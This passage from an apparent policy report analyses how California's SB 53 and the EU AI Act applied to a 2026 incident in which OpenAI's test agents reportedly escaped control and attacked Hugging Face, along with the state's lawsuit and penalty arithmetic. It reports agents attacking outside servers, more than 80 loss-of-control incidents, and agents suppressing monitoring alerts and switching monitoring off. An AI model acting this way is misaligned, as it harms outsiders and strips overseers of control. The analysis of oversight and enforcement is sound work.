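The effect of the rules is hard to separate from OpenAI's concern for its reputation and customers. OpenAI sells agents to businesses, which need to believe that the agents will not attack other people's servers. The company stresses in its technical report that customers' versions have protections that the tested models lacked, and that in preliminary experiments these protections cut the tendency to attack infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI has a commercial reason to publicise that figure, and nobody outside the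 company has confirmed it.

OpenAI also showed signs of real alarm. It called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and gave outsiders access to more than a thousand unedited records. It also stopped work on a model and shelved a release, and because these steps cost money, they are more convincing than a statement. But while the warnings were internal, the company interrupted its cyber tests only briefly, for repairs in early July. It changed course after the harm reached an outsider and became public, and that timing fits fear for its reputation at least as well as concern about safety.

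Regulation could have had its greatest influence on the September disclosure policy. By then California's attorney general had begun investigating, and politicians were discussing stricter reporting duties. A company that expects a mandatory rule has good reason to write a voluntary one first. Internal emails might show which motive mattered most, but METR's investigators were not asked to look into motives.

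### Failed laws or laws with a gap

The 2026 incidents can be read as a failure of the rules. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and it lists loss of control and unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangers it is meant to address. Yet after weeks of warnings, agents escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, and state officials said the developer did not have to report the incident.

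The other reading is that these rules were not written to cover such an event. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish plans and report disasters, and lawmakers deliberately removed milder incidents from the definition. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models on the market. On this reading, the event does not show that the laws failed, because they did not forbid it.

The second reading is closer to the truth for incident reporting in California. The gap was foreseeable, and because it came from particular amendments, legislators can close it by changing a few words. The case therefore counts strongly against SB 53's present definition but only weakly against reporting duties in general.

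The framework duty, by contrast, covers internal use and models that evade oversight. If OpenAI promised no relevant protections in its framework, the incident shows the drawback of letting companies set their own standards. If OpenAI promised protections that it did not provide, it broke the law and the failure lies in enforcement. The published evidence does not show which is true.

European rules came closer to covering the attack, since the Code requires strong security, reports on cybersecurity breaches and attention to risks during development. But no one could be penalized for breaking them until three weeks after the attack began. The events of July 2026 therefore provide little evidence about how well the European system works with its full powers.

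### What one case can support

The July 2026 case is enough to show that SB 53 does not guarantee that a developer will tell the state if its powerful model escapes and attacks someone. The case also shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, so rules that apply only from release come too late for some risks.

We cannot tell from one attack how much the laws reduce risk overall. Suppose the chance of at least one such attack in 2026 was 60% if the laws did nothing and 45% if they worked (both figures are invented). Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely would, after the attack, be about 57% confident that the laws did nothing. The attack was dramatic, but it changes the odds only slightly because it was fairly likely in either case.

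The known cases are also a biased sample. This one became public because Hugging Face noticed the intruder and disclosed it. CNA reports that companies disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California's attorney general counts 80 known incidents involving OpenAI's models. Without a common definition and a duty to report, a rise in that number next year could mean that agents are escaping more often or only that companies are more willing to disclose it.

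## What regulators have done with their powers

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The European Commission has started questioning developers. Neither appears to have fined anyone under the new AI rules.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, less than six weeks after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s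 claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the framework calls for these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had given this explanation in the safety report released with the model. Its tests had not shown such autonomy, and its internal experts agreed. The company also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

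Even on OpenAI's reading, it matters what the framework requires when the company can't tell how autonomous a model is. OpenAI has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. If the safeguards apply unless OpenAI has ruled out autonomy, those tests may not have been enough. If they apply only after a test shows autonomy, a poor test makes the model easier to release. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

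Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have admitted its mistake or changed the text before the release. Changing the text would have been legal and easy, since SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks. The complaint was therefore about whether OpenAI kept a promise it could have withdrawn. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little.

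The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any result since. Other developers therefore still don't know whether ambiguous wording in a framework protects them, and they have no new reason to write more clearly.

### From the subpoena to the lawsuit

The July attack produced a much stronger response. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the state's complaint, gives the date of service as 30 September. Bonta made the subpoena public the next day, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and sued 47 days after serving it.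 Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) describes the case as the first by any state over the agents' cyberattacks.

The first of the state's two claims is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models without either. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack.

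Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert about its own systems led it to the connection. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked and for applying any reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident.

The second claim is public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. This may be harder to prove, because the July attack mainly damaged one company and no published account mentions an injury. To show a wider pattern, the state also cites intrusions into software repositories, websites and government databases. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions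 and internet users is greater than the social value of unsafe testing.

The evidence for that pattern is largely a number OpenAI supplied. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta speaks of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. State officials said the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If all of these cases did too, OpenAI could lawfully have reported none of them.

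Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

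OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The company also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

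OpenAI is the only developer Bonta has sued over these incidents, although Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar ones. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. Other companies' failures don't make OpenAI's testing lawful. If OpenAI learned of them before its own tests went wrong, they might even help the state by showing that the danger was well known.

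OpenAI's reply points to a problem with relying on lawsuits. The state draws on the company's own disclosures, including its admission that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. If other companies respond by publishing less so that prosecutors have less to quote, the next failure could be harder to study. A broadly defined reporting duty would reduce this problem because companies would also risk a penalty for staying silent.

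### What the state wants from the court

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, end the alleged nuisance and give up any profits from the conduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. The penalties would come to $400,000 if the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, and $88 million if it did the same for each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the state counts in the Hugging Face attack.

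A court order could matter much more than either sum, because it could require safeguards during testing that SB 53 leaves to the developer's framework. But the judge would have to decide what counts as safe, and an order merely to monitor the agents could be inadequate. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. A useful order would need to specify how well the monitoring must resist interference from the agents.

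Litigation could take a long time. California's public-nuisance case against makers of lead paint began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. A settlement with OpenAI could come much sooner and might include outside checks that the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025.

### Whether the state relies on SB 53

The state does not seem to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. The caption of the complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance remedies, and press accounts list the same two claims.

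A breach of SB 53 could still be part of the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and a plaintiff can try to prove one by showing that the defendant broke another statute. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which closely resembles a breach of SB 53. Headwaters Wire reports a more specific allegation, that OpenAI did not implement the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework. If a court agreed, and if the models were large enough for SB 53 to apply, the same facts could support finding a violation of that law. The caption alone does not show whether Bonta makes this argument.

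The Unfair Competition Law lets him challenge any misleading statement about safety without first proving how much compute a model used or that an event fits the definition of a critical safety incident. He can also ask for court orders and the surrender of profits. These advantages are more likely to explain his choice of laws than the size of the penalties, since 80 violations could cost up to $80 million under SB 53, compared with $400,000 in this case.

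Bonta could probably have quoted OpenAI's framework without SB 53, because OpenAI had published one long before the law required it. But SB 53 may have helped indirectly by making it riskier for OpenAI to drop the framework, which the state can now compare with the company's conduct.

Other states provide a rough test of this because they have opened inquiries without a law like California's. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena to OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law. Fifteen states also demanded more transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement mistakenly states that OpenAI released the experimental model in July. The error matters because some legal duties depend on release.

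Private groups are using the Unfair Competition Law too. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating it. The four plaintiff organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, are asking for court orders, not money. Private plaintiffs under this law normally have to show that they themselves lost money or property, which could be difficult for campaign groups. If they succeed, the case would affect four developers that the state has not sued over the incidents.

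### Europe's first information requests

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first information requests in late August, although accounts differ on the day, and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. It does not appear to have announced any model evaluations, corrective orders or fines.

This is not surprising after less than four months, because the AI Act sets out a sequence of steps:

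1. The Commission can request documents and information from a provider, and may hold a structured dialogue with it first.
2. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. If an evaluation gives rise to a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary.
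4. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The provider can then challenge the decision at the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case that began with the questions of November 2026 would end in late 2028, when the models involved would probably be obsolete. An evaluation or a restriction on a model could come sooner than a fine and would be more useful against an immediate danger.

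Information requests can still change what a company does, because the Commission can also fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer. If OpenAI had answered the Commission the way Bonta alleges it answered him, the answer alone could have been a violation. In California, when a company resists a state official's subpoena, the official usually has to ask a court to enforce it.

An open letter has criticised the European system because its strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. That is largely true of the first step, in which providers report their own training compute. Suppose officials know from outside sources that a company used 10,000 chips for 30 days. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the total would be about 1.04×10²⁵ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the chips ran an eighth slower, it would be about 9.1×10²⁴ FLOP, just below. Officials would need the company's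 training records to tell which figure was right.

This weakness matters most for companies near the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot plausibly claim that their best models fall below it. Their important declarations are about what the model can do, whether a new version is "similarly safe or safer", and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge all of these, but only if it requests the evidence and has people who can find mistakes in it.

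### What a violation would cost

In August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running at about $40 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 13 minutes. The European maximum, 3% of annual turnover, would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. But the Act bases the fine on the preceding financial year's turnover, so for a company with the same current revenue that had doubled since then, the maximum would be $600 million.

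A company that thinks about breaking a rule also has to consider how likely it is to pay. The expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it:

| Chance of the maximum penalty | Expected cost under SB 53 | Expected cost under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $12 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $120 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $600 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $1.2 billion |

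The chance of paying a fine is lower than the chance that somebody notices the violation, because the regulator must also prove it. If a regulator has a 50% chance of noticing a violation and then a 50% chance of proving it, and the average fine is 40% of the maximum, the expected fine is 10% of the maximum.

Whether that deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a new model would add 5% to annual revenue, or $2 billion, and the company could release it four weeks earlier by skipping the required outside tests. It would gain about $154 million in revenue. Under the AI Act, a company that cared only about money would skip the tests if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below about 13%. Under SB 53, it would break the equivalent promise in its framework even if it were certain to be fined, unless the state could count at least 154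 separate violations.

Better detection therefore raises the expected cost of a violation far more in Europe than in California. Each additional percentage point in the chance of the maximum penalty adds $12 million in Europe and $10,000 in California. At the $250,000 salary assumed earlier for compliance staff, $12 million would pay 48 inspectors for a year, and $10,000 would pay one for about two weeks. California could hire excellent inspectors and still not deter a large developer through SB 53's penalties alone.

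A company caught breaking the rules can lose sales as well as pay a fine. If Europe provided a quarter of OpenAI's revenue, an order that kept all its models off the European market would cost the company about $192 million a week, and the total would exceed the maximum fine in less than seven weeks. An order would probably cover only one model, and customers might switch to an older one, so the real loss would be smaller. But regulators can threaten an order before they have proved everything needed for a fine.

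Companies also respond to pressures other than legal penalties. According to Headwaters Wire, the state says OpenAI paused training its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. If that idled a hypothetical 100,000 chips, each costing $2 an hour, the six days cost about $29 million, or 29 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. Any pause on that scale would cost more than the penalty, so fear of customers' reactions, lawsuits or a disaster can evidently outweigh the fine. However, these pressures are strongest after a failure becomes public, and SB 53's penalties are meant to influence companies before then.

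### Who can check what the companies say

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the Commission's website, but they included economists, administrators and people who promote the use of AI. Only some of them supervise the most capable models. Outside experts appointed by the Commission can fill part of the gap in staff if they are independent of the developers and the developers cooperate.

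California has less access. The emergency office that receives incident reports cannot demand to test a model, and Attorney General Bonta's main tools are subpoenas and lawsuits. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers under his name. They can hire technical experts, but the experts can't analyse records that OpenAI has not handed over. Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. Even after a subpoena and a lawsuit, the state still depends partly on volunteers, who may include OpenAI employees.

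Even with full access, investigating every incident would take a lot of work. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack took six days and used $400,000 in computing credits. At that rate, 80 incidents would take one team about 16 months and cost $32 million in credits. Most of the incidents were probably smaller, so the cost should be lower. An official would still need a way to choose which incidents deserve a full investigation, and the company's own descriptions are a poor basis for that choice.

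Regulators must also be able to check the tools that companies use to supervise their models. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that groups such as METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An inspector learns very little by confirming that a monitor exists. It would be better to have an expert team try to get an agent's misbehaviour past the monitor, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic, and try again whenever the company changes the model or the monitor.

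### Federal attempts to override state laws

State enforcement also depends on whether the federal government lets the states' laws stand. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then considered a similar provision for the annual defence bill. 36 attorneys general, including California's, wrote to Congress to oppose it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out of the bill.

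President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The threat still gives companies a reason to delay expensive compliance work, because a developer that thinks a law has a 50% chance of being struck down can expect half the penalty for ignoring it.

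The older laws in Bonta's case might be less vulnerable than SB 53 to a federal ban on state AI laws. The Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law apply to every kind of business, so a ban might not cover them, depending on its wording. Bonta could then continue his lawsuit even if SB 53 no longer applied. The state would lose SB 53's requirements that developers publish a framework and report incidents, and would have to rely more on what it could uncover after something had gone wrong.

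A federal law could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. If Congress passed the bill and overrode the state laws, the effect on safety would depend on who chose the auditors, what they could examine, and whether anyone could stop a release after a bad result.
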